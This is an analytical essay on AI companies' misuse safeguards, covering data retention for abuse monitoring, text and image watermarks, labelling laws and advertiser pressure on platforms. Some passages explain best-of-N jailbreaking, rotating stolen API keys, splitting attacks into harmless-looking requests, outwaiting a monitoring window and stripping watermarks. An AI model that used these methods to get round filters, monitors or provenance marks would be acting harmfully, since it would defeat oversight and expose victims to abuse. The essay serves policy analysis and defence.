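Investors didn't appear to punish Anthropic for the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, jumped on the news. Investors may have thought that a serious misuse scandal would cost more than a delay, or they may have taken the pause as a sign that Anthropic's unreleased models were very strong. The announcement also covered the training delay and proposals for new laws, so the rise in the share price doesn't show what investors thought of the filters.

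## Keeping customers' data to catch abuse

A filter that checks one request at a time does little to stop an attacker who can keep trying. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If a filter independently blocks each variation with 99% probability, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. If the company closes the account after 20 blocked requests, the chance falls to 18%.

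A company could catch some abuse by counting blocked requests, without storing any text. It needs the text to catch abuse when the filter would allow every request, as with a romance scammer who asks for one harmless-looking message at a time. Stored text also lets investigators who discover a new method of attack search the past month for other people using it.

### What investigators had to connect

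Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one campaign management service. The activist's software searched public code for API keys, the passwords that let a customer's programs use Claude, and rotated among the keys it found. This mixed the activist's requests with those of each key's owner. To recognise the attacks as a single operation, investigators would have to separate the activist's requests from each owner's, then match them across unrelated customers.

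Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for ransom, used one victim's key for about three weeks. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. In this case, the clue was a change in how one customer's key was used over time. The owner's privacy terms also apply to whoever steals the key, so if the owner has zero data retention, the AI provider discards the thief's prompts too.

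A group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead AI agent divided the work among many others running in parallel, and the group saved target lists and stolen passwords so that each new session could resume where the last had stopped. Monitoring had to piece together work spread over many agents and sessions.

All three operations used Claude models that Anthropic's 30-day storage rule doesn't cover, so Anthropic caught them under its older terms. These cases are good evidence that keeping records helps catch abuse, but weaker evidence that Anthropic needed to extend storage to customers with zero data retention. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and it can't describe the operations it missed.

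OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives much the same account of the danger, including attackers who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. OpenAI was still selling zero data retention, so it had a commercial reason to play down the need for records.

Serious cases are rare. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. Even ten times that number would be less than 1% of the 1.45 million accounts it banned for all reasons in half a year. The case for abuse monitoring therefore depends on how much damage each serious abuser can do.

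### The dispute over 30 days of storage

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, businesses with zero data retention had to accept 30 days of storage to use it. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after software flags it, and they can't alter the log of what they opened. Under the same practices, Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to DeepLearning.AI's analysis *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

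Some customers stayed away because of the data retention. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Over Data Retention* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 but left other Claude models available. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. For banks and hospitals, the obstacle was often administrative. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that trusting Anthropic, as one more company, with sensitive data meant notifying customers, reworking contracts and satisfying internal storage rules.

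These customers could keep using older Claude models on their existing terms, or they could switch to OpenAI, which also keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days by default but lets approved business customers opt out. Anthropic had withdrawn that exception for its best models. In an August risk report, Anthropic conceded that customers used to zero data retention would dislike its rule, and that it could lose business unless competitors adopted a similar one.

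On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to change its own rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, and a public beta opened on 23 November.

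OpenAI's preview may have hastened Anthropic's announcement, but it probably didn't prompt the design, because eight members of a banking security group had already spent months working on it with Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock market listing, so it had good reason to listen to customers. Anthropic had reversed Fable 5's hidden filter within a day, but building a new storage system took longer.

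Anthropic also made a temporary concession that weakened its safeguards. In June it had argued that models this capable needed monitoring across requests, but from September it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to customers' internal applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude. The filters on individual requests still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. Choosing the customers reduces the risk that one of them is malicious, but someone could still steal a trusted customer's key.

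### How the new systems work

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can choose to store the data themselves, hold the encryption keys and exclude Anthropic's staff from reviewing it. The table shows the arrangement for a customer that chooses all three, beside OpenAI's system:

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
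| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic's software, operated by the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | OpenAI's software |
| Who sees an alert | The customer's security team | The customer sees the full alert; OpenAI sees its category and severity |
| Who pays for storage | The customer pays its cloud provider; Anthropic charges nothing | The customer, if it uses its own storage |

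If Anthropic's software finds a suspicious pattern in a rolling window of recent traffic, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that the alert contains no prompts or responses, so security staff have to find the conversations in their own storage. They then report back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

Reviewing alerts may cost a customer more than storing text. If a company receives 200 alerts a month and each takes half an hour to investigate, its security team spends 100 hours on them. Anthropic avoids most of that work, but the customer's reviewers know the business better and can quickly recognise when an apparent attack was a planned security test.

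### When the customer is the abuser

A bank will want to act on an alert about a stolen key, because the bank is a victim. It has less reason to report that an employee used Claude to break into a competitor's network, because the competitor suffers the harm and reporting it could expose the bank to a lawsuit. If the whole company is abusive, its own staff receive the alert. Anthropic's threat report includes commercial spyware vendors among the groups that misused Claude, so this could happen if such a vendor passed the eligibility checks.

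OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI receives a signal even if the customer would rather hide the problem, and can use it to decide whether to act against the account. But the signal's category and severity are weak evidence for a ban, since criminals and security firms can set off the same alert. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the relevant conversations and appeal.

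For severe risks, OpenAI reserves the right to end zero data retention for a particular customer on particular models, and to let its staff read content that its classifiers flag. It promises to notify the customer in writing first, which protects honest customers from secret inspection but also gives dishonest customers time to move their work elsewhere.

Anthropic relies more on choosing eligible customers, filtering individual requests and hearing back from security teams. A front company could get past all three by passing the eligibility checks, splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests that the filter would allow, and dismissing the alert. Anthropic would then have to act on its software's findings without a person having read the conversations.

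Reviewing each customer separately can also hide an attack that uses several customers' keys. If the French-speaking activist had used five companies' keys under the new system, each company would have held only part of the evidence. Each company's security team could have found strange requests but couldn't have compared them with another company's records. Anthropic's investigators could have made that comparison only if the companies had shared what they found.

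Patient attackers may also escape detection. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the length of its rolling window. With a 30-day window, software couldn't compare two steps that an attacker took six weeks apart. Anthropic's argument that detection requires storing data for a "meaningful period of time" is reasonable, but the company hasn't shown that 30 days is the right period.

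A company that monitors how customers use its model can loosen its filters, because it has another chance to notice an abuser. On Amazon Bedrock, a service for using AI models through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic opens its programme for vetted security work only to customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A security firm that accepts monitoring can therefore apply to have fewer of its requests blocked.

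### The privacy objection

The best argument for zero data retention is that nobody can steal, leak or demand in court what a company doesn't have. In the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention. A promise not to train on stored data, or not to read it without cause, wouldn't have given the same protection.

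Storing customers' data can also harm people who never chose the AI provider. A law firm's prompts may contain a client's secrets, and a hospital's may describe a patient's illness. If a thief obtains those records, the client or patient suffers an outside harm, as the victim of an unmonitored attack would. Counting only the harm that monitoring prevents therefore overstates the net benefit of storage.

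Moving the records to the customer's cloud account reduces this risk, especially if the customer already keeps similar records there. But Popular AI (2026) argues in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a mandatory copy does not eliminate it. A thief could still break into the customer's account. It is also unsettled whether a court could order the disclosure of records on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

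*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that software has to decrypt conversations to analyse them, even if no employee can read the result. When the two plans became public, neither company had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for an alert. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, which helps customers examine the design but doesn't replace an outside check that the software matches that design.

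Still, the AI provider's computers have to process a prompt to answer it, so a customer that uses the model already trusts the provider's software to some degree. Many businesses also monitor their own employees for theft and sabotage. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against a copy held by Anthropic than against automated monitoring of records that the customer controls. Some data, such as the ARC Prize Foundation's secret test questions, is too sensitive even for automated monitoring, and a customer may reasonably decide not to use the model for it.

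### What large buyers changed

Business customers changed who held the records and who could read them, but the monitoring continued. The Stack reported that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can check.

This outcome makes commercial sense. Suppose storage at Anthropic would prevent $50 million a year in losses from misuse but drive away customers worth $200 million. Anthropic would lose $150 million by requiring it. If storage at the customer preserves 70% of the benefit, or $35 million, and drives away customers worth only $20 million, Anthropic gains $15 million.

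Large buyers could weaken monitoring further by moving to a provider that doesn't require it. OpenAI lists zero data retention both with and without Private Safety Processing, so some approved customers may be able to avoid checks that span multiple requests. If every leading provider required such checks, a customer would gain less by threatening to leave.

The buyers who won these changes were unusually powerful. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Its June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its most capable models. OpenAI's new system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Individual subscribers who dislike having their conversations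 stored can cancel, but they have little chance of getting either company to redesign its monitoring.

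## Watermarks and labels that reveal AI-made content

Marking AI output doesn't require a company to store conversations or block requests, but it can still drive users away because some don't want a teacher or client to find out that AI wrote their text.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from several likely candidates. In a simple watermarking scheme, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green", and the model slightly favours that half. Readers don't notice, because "overcast" and "grey" both suit a sentence about cold weather. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark by working out which tokens were green and counting them.

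About half the tokens in unmarked text will be green by chance. Let T be the number of tokens in a passage, g the number that are green, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The detector calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the surplus of green tokens divided by the typical size of a chance deviation. If T = 200, γ = 0.5 and g = 130, the surplus is 30 and the typical deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high. A passage of 50 tokens with the same 65% green share would score only 2.1, which about one unmarked passage in 60 would reach.

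Editing weakens the signal by more than the share of tokens changed. Suppose the green half depends on the four preceding tokens, and someone replaces a random quarter of the 200 tokens. A token still carries the signal only if it and the four before it are unchanged, which happens 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the time. The expected score drops from 4.2 to about 1.0, and unmarked text often scores that high.

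The signal is also weak where the model has little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. After "Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so that word can't carry the watermark's signal. Computer code often has the same problem.

Favouring green words slightly changes how a model writes. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme at OpenAI that avoids this. The key and the preceding words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. This number looks random, and the model picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's usual probability. Suppose "overcast" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, while "grey" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.8. Their scores are 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "grey". Over many sentences it would choose "overcast" 60% of the time, as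 it would without a watermark. But the chosen words tend to have high r, which someone with the key can check. Aaronson writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that Google based its SynthID text watermark on this scheme, and that Anthropic based Claude's on Google's.

### Signed metadata and image watermarks

Images and audio can also carry signed metadata. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An image generator writes a note of what made the file and when, computes a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

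OpenAI argued in 2024 that signed metadata, unlike a text watermark, produces no false positives, because a forger can't sign as OpenAI without its secret key. But a screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and many websites discard the metadata when someone uploads a file.

Google's SynthID for images hides a signal in the pixels. The signal can survive a screenshot but carries less information than a signed C2PA note. OpenAI has used C2PA on images since 2024. It added SynthID in May 2026 and extended it to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's public checking tool. If the tool finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, since someone may have removed the mark or used another company's generator.

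### Why OpenAI held back its text watermark

OpenAI was much slower to mark text. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that the company had had a text watermark ready for about a year. According to a summary of the report in The Decoder (2024), the detector was 99.9% effective given enough text. A detector can catch 99.9% of marked texts and still wrongly flag many people's own writing, and the figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

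OpenAI commissioned two surveys in April 2023. In the first, which was worldwide, supporters of a tool for detecting AI text outnumbered opponents four to one. In the second, a survey of ChatGPT users, almost 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not, and 69% thought that tools for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations (Willison, 2024).

The surveys are compatible because they asked different groups. Most people worldwide would lose nothing if ChatGPT marked its text, and they might gain from knowing what they were reading. The drawbacks would fall on ChatGPT's users. Some of the 30% may have wanted to cheat, but others may have written honestly and feared being falsely accused.

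TechSpot thought the 30% figure was probably the main reason for the delay, but left out the condition that a rival had no watermarks. A user who dislikes watermarks has less reason to leave ChatGPT if every other chatbot has them too. The survey also doesn't show how much use OpenAI would have lost. If 30% of users cut their use by a fifth, for example, total use would fall by 6%.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said that its method held up well against small changes such as paraphrasing, but that it was "trivial" to evade by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. The last method works because the watermark depends on neighbouring tokens, and deleting the characters changes which tokens are neighbours.

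The company also worried about people who write in English as a second language and use ChatGPT to improve their drafts. The detector would correctly find that they had used AI, and a teacher or employer might treat that as cheating.

These were real weaknesses, but a watermark still catches careless cheats even if determined ones can evade it. In June 2024, staff decided to look for less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, and feared that without one, "we risk credibility as responsible actors."

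### Google tested quality rather than detectability

Google DeepMind tested its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in live use. By Anthropic's account, DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of the traffic of its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference from the unmarked model in how often people gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

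The live test is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers noticeably worse, because it recorded how people reacted to answers in ordinary use. But a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer. A student might rate an essay highly and still stop using Gemini after learning that her university could detect the watermark.

Google's result doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to expect losses. But OpenAI's survey, which did ask about detection, measured what people said they would do, and many people who threaten to leave a service stay. The survey also dates from April 2023, when chatbots were new to most of the public.

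OpenAI could now measure users' reaction directly, because it began marking ChatGPT text in the EU, but not elsewhere, in the autumn of 2026. If use in the EU fell relative to other regions, that would suggest users dislike their text being detectable. The drop wouldn't fully answer the survey's question, though, because OpenAI's main rivals must mark their text in the EU too.

### One unmarked rival

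A watermark mostly benefits people who read AI text, including teachers, editors and voters, who may never pay the company that marks it. The company pays to build the watermark and loses any customers who dislike it, so it has little commercial reason to act first.

A rival that doesn't mark its text also makes everyone else's watermark less useful. Suppose students hand in 200 essays, 40 of them written by two equally popular chatbots. If both chatbots mark their text, and a detector catches 95% of marked essays and never flags a human-written one, it finds 38 of the 40. An essay that isn't flagged then has about a 1% chance of being AI-written. If only one chatbot marks its text, the detector finds 19, and the chance rises to about 12%. If the students who cheat all move to the unmarked chatbot, the detector finds none, and the chance is 20%, the same as without the detector.

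Willison concluded in 2024 that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. That is too strong, because watermarking can still identify content from people who don't bother to switch to a tool without it, although those who most want to deceive have the most reason to switch. A law that covers every large provider reduces the competitive disadvantage, but it can't stop someone from running a freely downloadable model on their own computer with the watermark switched off.

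The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that many image tools have little incentive to mark their output, so OpenAI's marks don't help identify images from less scrupulous sources.

### The marking laws

The EU, California and China now require AI companies to mark some of their output. The EU planned a single starting date, but an amendment in July 2026 gave existing systems four more months, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The California column describes the law as amended in 2025.

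| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones | 2 August 2026 for AI companies; 1 January 2027 for large platforms | 1 September 2025 |
| AI companies | Machine-readable marks in text, images, audio and video | Hidden marks in images, audio and video, and a free detection tool, if the service has over a million monthly users | Visible labels on content that could mislead, and hidden labels in file metadata |
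| Others | Professional users must visibly disclose deepfakes | Platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Platforms must look for hidden labels and add visible ones |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately | No fixed fine; regulators apply other laws |

California's law doesn't cover text, which OpenAI had hesitated to watermark. The EU's law covers text, except for very short passages. A voluntary EU code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. Information Age reports that the code has around 190 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

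### What changed at the AI companies

Anthropic announced in August that its new Claude models would watermark text "to comply with the EU AI Act". It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. Customers can't turn the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The firm took Anthropic's choice to disclose the change in a help page as a sign that the change was made for compliance.

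Some business customers had reason to object. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that public relations teams could end up with an AI mark on press releases that people had drafted and Claude had only tidied. Anthropic answers that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a few grammar corrections would probably leave too little to detect. But a translation is fully marked, even if a person wrote the original. The watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

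OpenAI introduced a text watermark, textGrain, in October, more than three years after its surveys. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the step as a response to the AI Act. The watermark covers eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding agent, for users in the EU. Elsewhere, text from these products remains unmarked by default. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

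Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's test results. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. These rates are lower than the 99.9% reported in 2024, though that figure assumed enough text and may have measured something else.

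OpenAI therefore released a watermark with much the same weaknesses it had cited as reasons not to release one. The law is the more obvious reason for the change, though the technology may have improved in other ways. By limiting the rollout to the EU, OpenAI also avoids losing users where no law requires it to mark text. The company's stated reason is that a regional launch leaves it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback."

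A regional watermark makes commercial sense. Suppose a company earns €20 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU, and expects marking text to cost 2% of its revenue in any region where it does so. Marking text in the EU would cost €100 million, while the largest possible fine would be €600 million. Marking is worth the cost if the company thinks it would otherwise have more than a one in six chance of that fine. Marking text everywhere would cost €400 million and wouldn't reduce the expected fine any further.

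Google began watermarking text before EU law required it. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google's October 2024 statement that SynthID-Text was already running in the Gemini chatbots. Google may gain more than other AI companies from recognising machine-written text because it also runs a search engine, though this is a guess about its motives. OpenAI was also early, marking images before the EU duty took effect. The law therefore seems to have made the most difference to text watermarking at companies that had not already adopted it.

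Companies can also limit the drawbacks of a watermark by restricting who may check for it. OpenAI offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. Anthropic offers its own to more groups, including regulators, media and educational organisations, and some businesses that need to check their own output. Restricting access makes it harder for cheats to keep editing until the mark disappears, and it protects people from accusations by amateurs. But most readers then can't check for the watermark, so users have less reason to fear it.

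### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Marks on images and videos help most people only if social networks turn them into visible labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for such marks. Only two platforms in the study, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal an AI label on something they made themselves.

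To see what platforms do in practice, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them in September 2026. A day later they checked for automatic labels:

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) |

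Of the 23 unlabelled uploads, 18 carried a machine-readable signal that the researchers could find with free tools, so missing marks explain at most five of the failures. TikTok says it reads C2PA data, but it labelled neither of the files made with OpenAI's tools.

The platforms also stripped most of the original signals from the files, so a video downloaded and reposted elsewhere would usually lack them. Only the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still find survived. This supports OpenAI's decision to watermark the pixels instead of relying on metadata alone.

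The results are still better than those of an earlier 2026 audit by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise. In that audit, Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube roughly half. The two audits used different AI tools, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the platforms improved.

Labels were less common on real posts about sensitive subjects. The researchers examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", and judged 43 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true share for such searches could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%. The researchers counted only fakes they could recognise, so they may have missed the most convincing ones.

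Some AI labels are hard to see. In one sample of Instagram posts, 40% of the labels appeared only in the description, which takes one or two clicks to open. Platforms may have a commercial reason to keep labels discreet, because some studies find that people engage less with posts labelled as AI-made. Even when an AI company has already paid to mark its content, a platform that shows every label clearly could lose some of the attention it sells to advertisers.

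## Advertisers, card networks and app stores

Advertisers benefit from the attention that discreet labels help preserve, but they can also push a platform towards stricter rules by moving their spending elsewhere. Card networks such as Visa, and Apple's and Google's app stores, can refuse to serve a company at all. In the ban threshold formula, a company's fear of losing such a partner raises L, its loss from leaving abusers alone.

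A business partner can pressure a company into adding safeguards only if the company would struggle to replace what the partner supplies. The abuse must also embarrass the partner enough to give it a reason to complain, and the partner must lose little money by leaving, or its threat to leave won't be believed. Suppose a site takes $80 million a year through a card network, which earns $1 million from it. If the network expects a scandal at the site to cost it $5 million, it gains by leaving, and the site should accept almost any safeguard that would persuade the network to stay. If the network earned $10 million from the site, it would lose more by leaving than by staying, and the site could ignore its complaints.

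| | Advertisers | Card networks | App stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply something essential | Most of a social network's revenue, but split among many buyers | Most online payments, with few substitutes | The main way onto phones, though a website still works |
| Embarrassed by the abuse | Strongly, if their ad appears beside it | When the public learns that they handle the payments | Less, since people mostly blame the app |
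| Able to leave | Easily, and they can return a month later | Easily from a small site, hardly at all from a huge one | Easily from a small app, less so from one that phone buyers expect |

### YouTube in 2017 and Facebook in 2020

In March 2017, AT&T, Verizon, Johnson & Johnson and many other companies withdrew advertising from YouTube after The Times of London found well-known brands' ads running on extremist videos. Within days, YouTube's owner, Google, promised better controls. In April it stopped running ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views, and in January 2018 it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. After advertisers withdrew again, this time over videos of children, Google also promised to have more than 10,000 people working on harmful content in 2018.

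The advertisers' withdrawals barely show in Google's accounts. Google's advertising revenue rose by about 20% in 2017, to $95 billion, and YouTube's advertising revenue grew from $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018. YouTube may have avoided a larger loss by acting quickly.

Advertisers mostly got distance from the abuse. The new thresholds removed ads from small channels but left the videos up, and an advertiser has little reason to care about a horrible video that its ad no longer appears on. Small video-makers bore part of the cost, although Google said that 99% of those affected by the 2018 rule had earned less than $100 in the previous year.

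Facebook faced a larger and better organised boycott in July 2020, when civil rights groups persuaded more than 1,000 companies to stop advertising there over its handling of hate speech. Pathmatics, a company that tracks advertising, estimated that nine of Facebook's 100 largest advertisers formally took part. Those nine spent about $0.5 million that month, down from $26.2 million a year earlier. The drop in their spending was roughly 0.4% of the $7 billion or so that Facebook was taking in from ads each month. Facebook's advertising revenue for the quarter rose 22%, to $21.2 billion.

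Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, most of them small businesses that couldn't easily do without it. By its own account, the largest 100 supplied only 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter. When big brands gave up ad slots, other bidders in Facebook's auction could take them. Some boycotters were cutting marketing anyway because of the pandemic, so they gave up little by pausing their Facebook ads.

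Mark Zuckerberg told staff that he wouldn't change policy over a small part of the company's revenue, and predicted that the advertisers would soon be back. Facebook still made concessions around that time. It began labelling posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy, agreed to an outside audit of how it protects advertisers, and accepted common industry definitions of harmful content that September. The boycott's cost can't explain these concessions, but bad publicity might, since the definitions and the audit were cheap.

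### The departures from X

Twitter depended much more on large brands and lost many of them after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. X later alleged in court that at least 18 members of an advertisers' alliance had stopped buying ads by the end of that year and that dozens more had cut back substantially, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*.

X has not regained the advertising revenue it earned as Twitter. MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026) compares X's $367 million of advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 with the $1.076 billion Twitter reported in its last public quarter in 2022, a fall of about two thirds. The 2026 figure was also $83 million lower than a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026). xAI, the Musk company that had absorbed X, took in $3.2 billion from all its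 businesses in 2025, less than the $4.4 billion Twitter earned from ads alone in 2022, according to Social Media Today.

Safety was only part of the reason for X's lost advertising. X had also lost users and sales staff, and Musk had publicly sworn at advertisers who left. Still, this was probably the heaviest loss advertisers have ever imposed on a large platform, and X didn't restore its old rules or its old safety team. Before suing advertisers, X gave brands more control over which posts their ads appear beside, which again kept ads away from unwanted posts without removing the posts.

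Musk could afford to refuse advertisers, and his companies now depend on them even less. X belongs to SpaceX, whose AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly from leasing out computing power (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). X's advertising revenue in the previous quarter was equal to about 5% of that.

### How advertisers lost the means to act together

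A single advertiser rarely spends enough to change a platform's rules. Suppose ten brands each spend $10 million a year on a platform, and the safeguard they want would cost it $30 million. The platform can afford to lose any one of them, but if four threaten to leave together, the safeguard would cost less than losing their $40 million. Such agreements raise concerns under competition law because buyers who can jointly demand a safeguard can also demand a discount.

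The advertisers' alliance in X's complaint was the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, launched it in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. In July 2024 the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of coordinating to cut off money from outlets it disliked. X sued the WFA and several advertisers in August, alleging an illegal boycott that had cost it billions. Two days later, GARM said it was stopping work because it couldn't afford to fight the case, Webster (2024) reported.

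Omnicom and Interpublic are rival agencies that buy ads on behalf of brands. When Omnicom wanted to buy Interpublic for $13.5 billion, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, barred it from withholding clients' advertising from a publisher because of the publisher's political or ideological viewpoint, unless a client expressly asks for that (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that Omnicom may not make agreements with other companies to the same end. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* points out that the final version also covered views about whether news reporting is accurate, so it seemed to go further than the draft.

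In April 2026 the FTC and eight states brought a case against three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which settled at once. The settlements last ten years, according to Columbia Gorge News. Havas later accepted similar terms, so orders now bind all six of the largest agencies. Together the six control more than $81 billion of US ad buying, according to the law firm Proskauer.

A brand can still tell its agency to keep its ads off X, but it now has to decide this for itself. The agencies can't agree on a shared minimum standard that would cover clients who never considered the question. The biggest brands have staff who can write their own rules, while a small regional retailer probably doesn't.

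### Whether joint boycotts do harm

The FTC argues that ad agencies should compete on brand safety as they do on price. One agency might exclude many sites for cautious clients, while another might exclude few and offer bolder clients cheaper ads. By agreeing on a common "Brand Safety Floor", the agencies allegedly avoided that competition and left clients with less choice. The FTC also objects that the floor excluded "misinformation", a disputed category, so a few companies could cut off much of a lawful news site's income over its opinions.

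The competition argument is fairly strong as applied to the agencies, because they are rivals selling the same service. But they settled, so no court tested the FTC's account of what they did. *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, from the consumer group Public Knowledge, describes the Omnicom order as an attempt to frighten agencies and says advertisers may lose the most from it. The speech argument also applies to the order itself, since choosing not to fund an outlet is a way of expressing a view.

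In March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case against the advertisers, ruling that X hadn't described the kind of injury competition law is meant to prevent. She found no claim that the advertisers were trying to help a rival social network monopolize the market, or that they had tried to stop anyone else from buying ads on X. They had only decided not to buy ads themselves. The WFA has always said that members could ignore GARM's standards.

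X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that the judge "asked the wrong questions and gave the wrong answers", as Law360's *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit* reports. The Justice Department backs X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). So does Yun (2026), who argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that when members of a trade association jointly bargain with a trading partner, the harm falls directly on that partner, whether or not one of the partner's competitors is involved. The American Antitrust Institute, which took neither side, agrees that X described the right kind of injury but takes no position on whether the boycott harmed competition.

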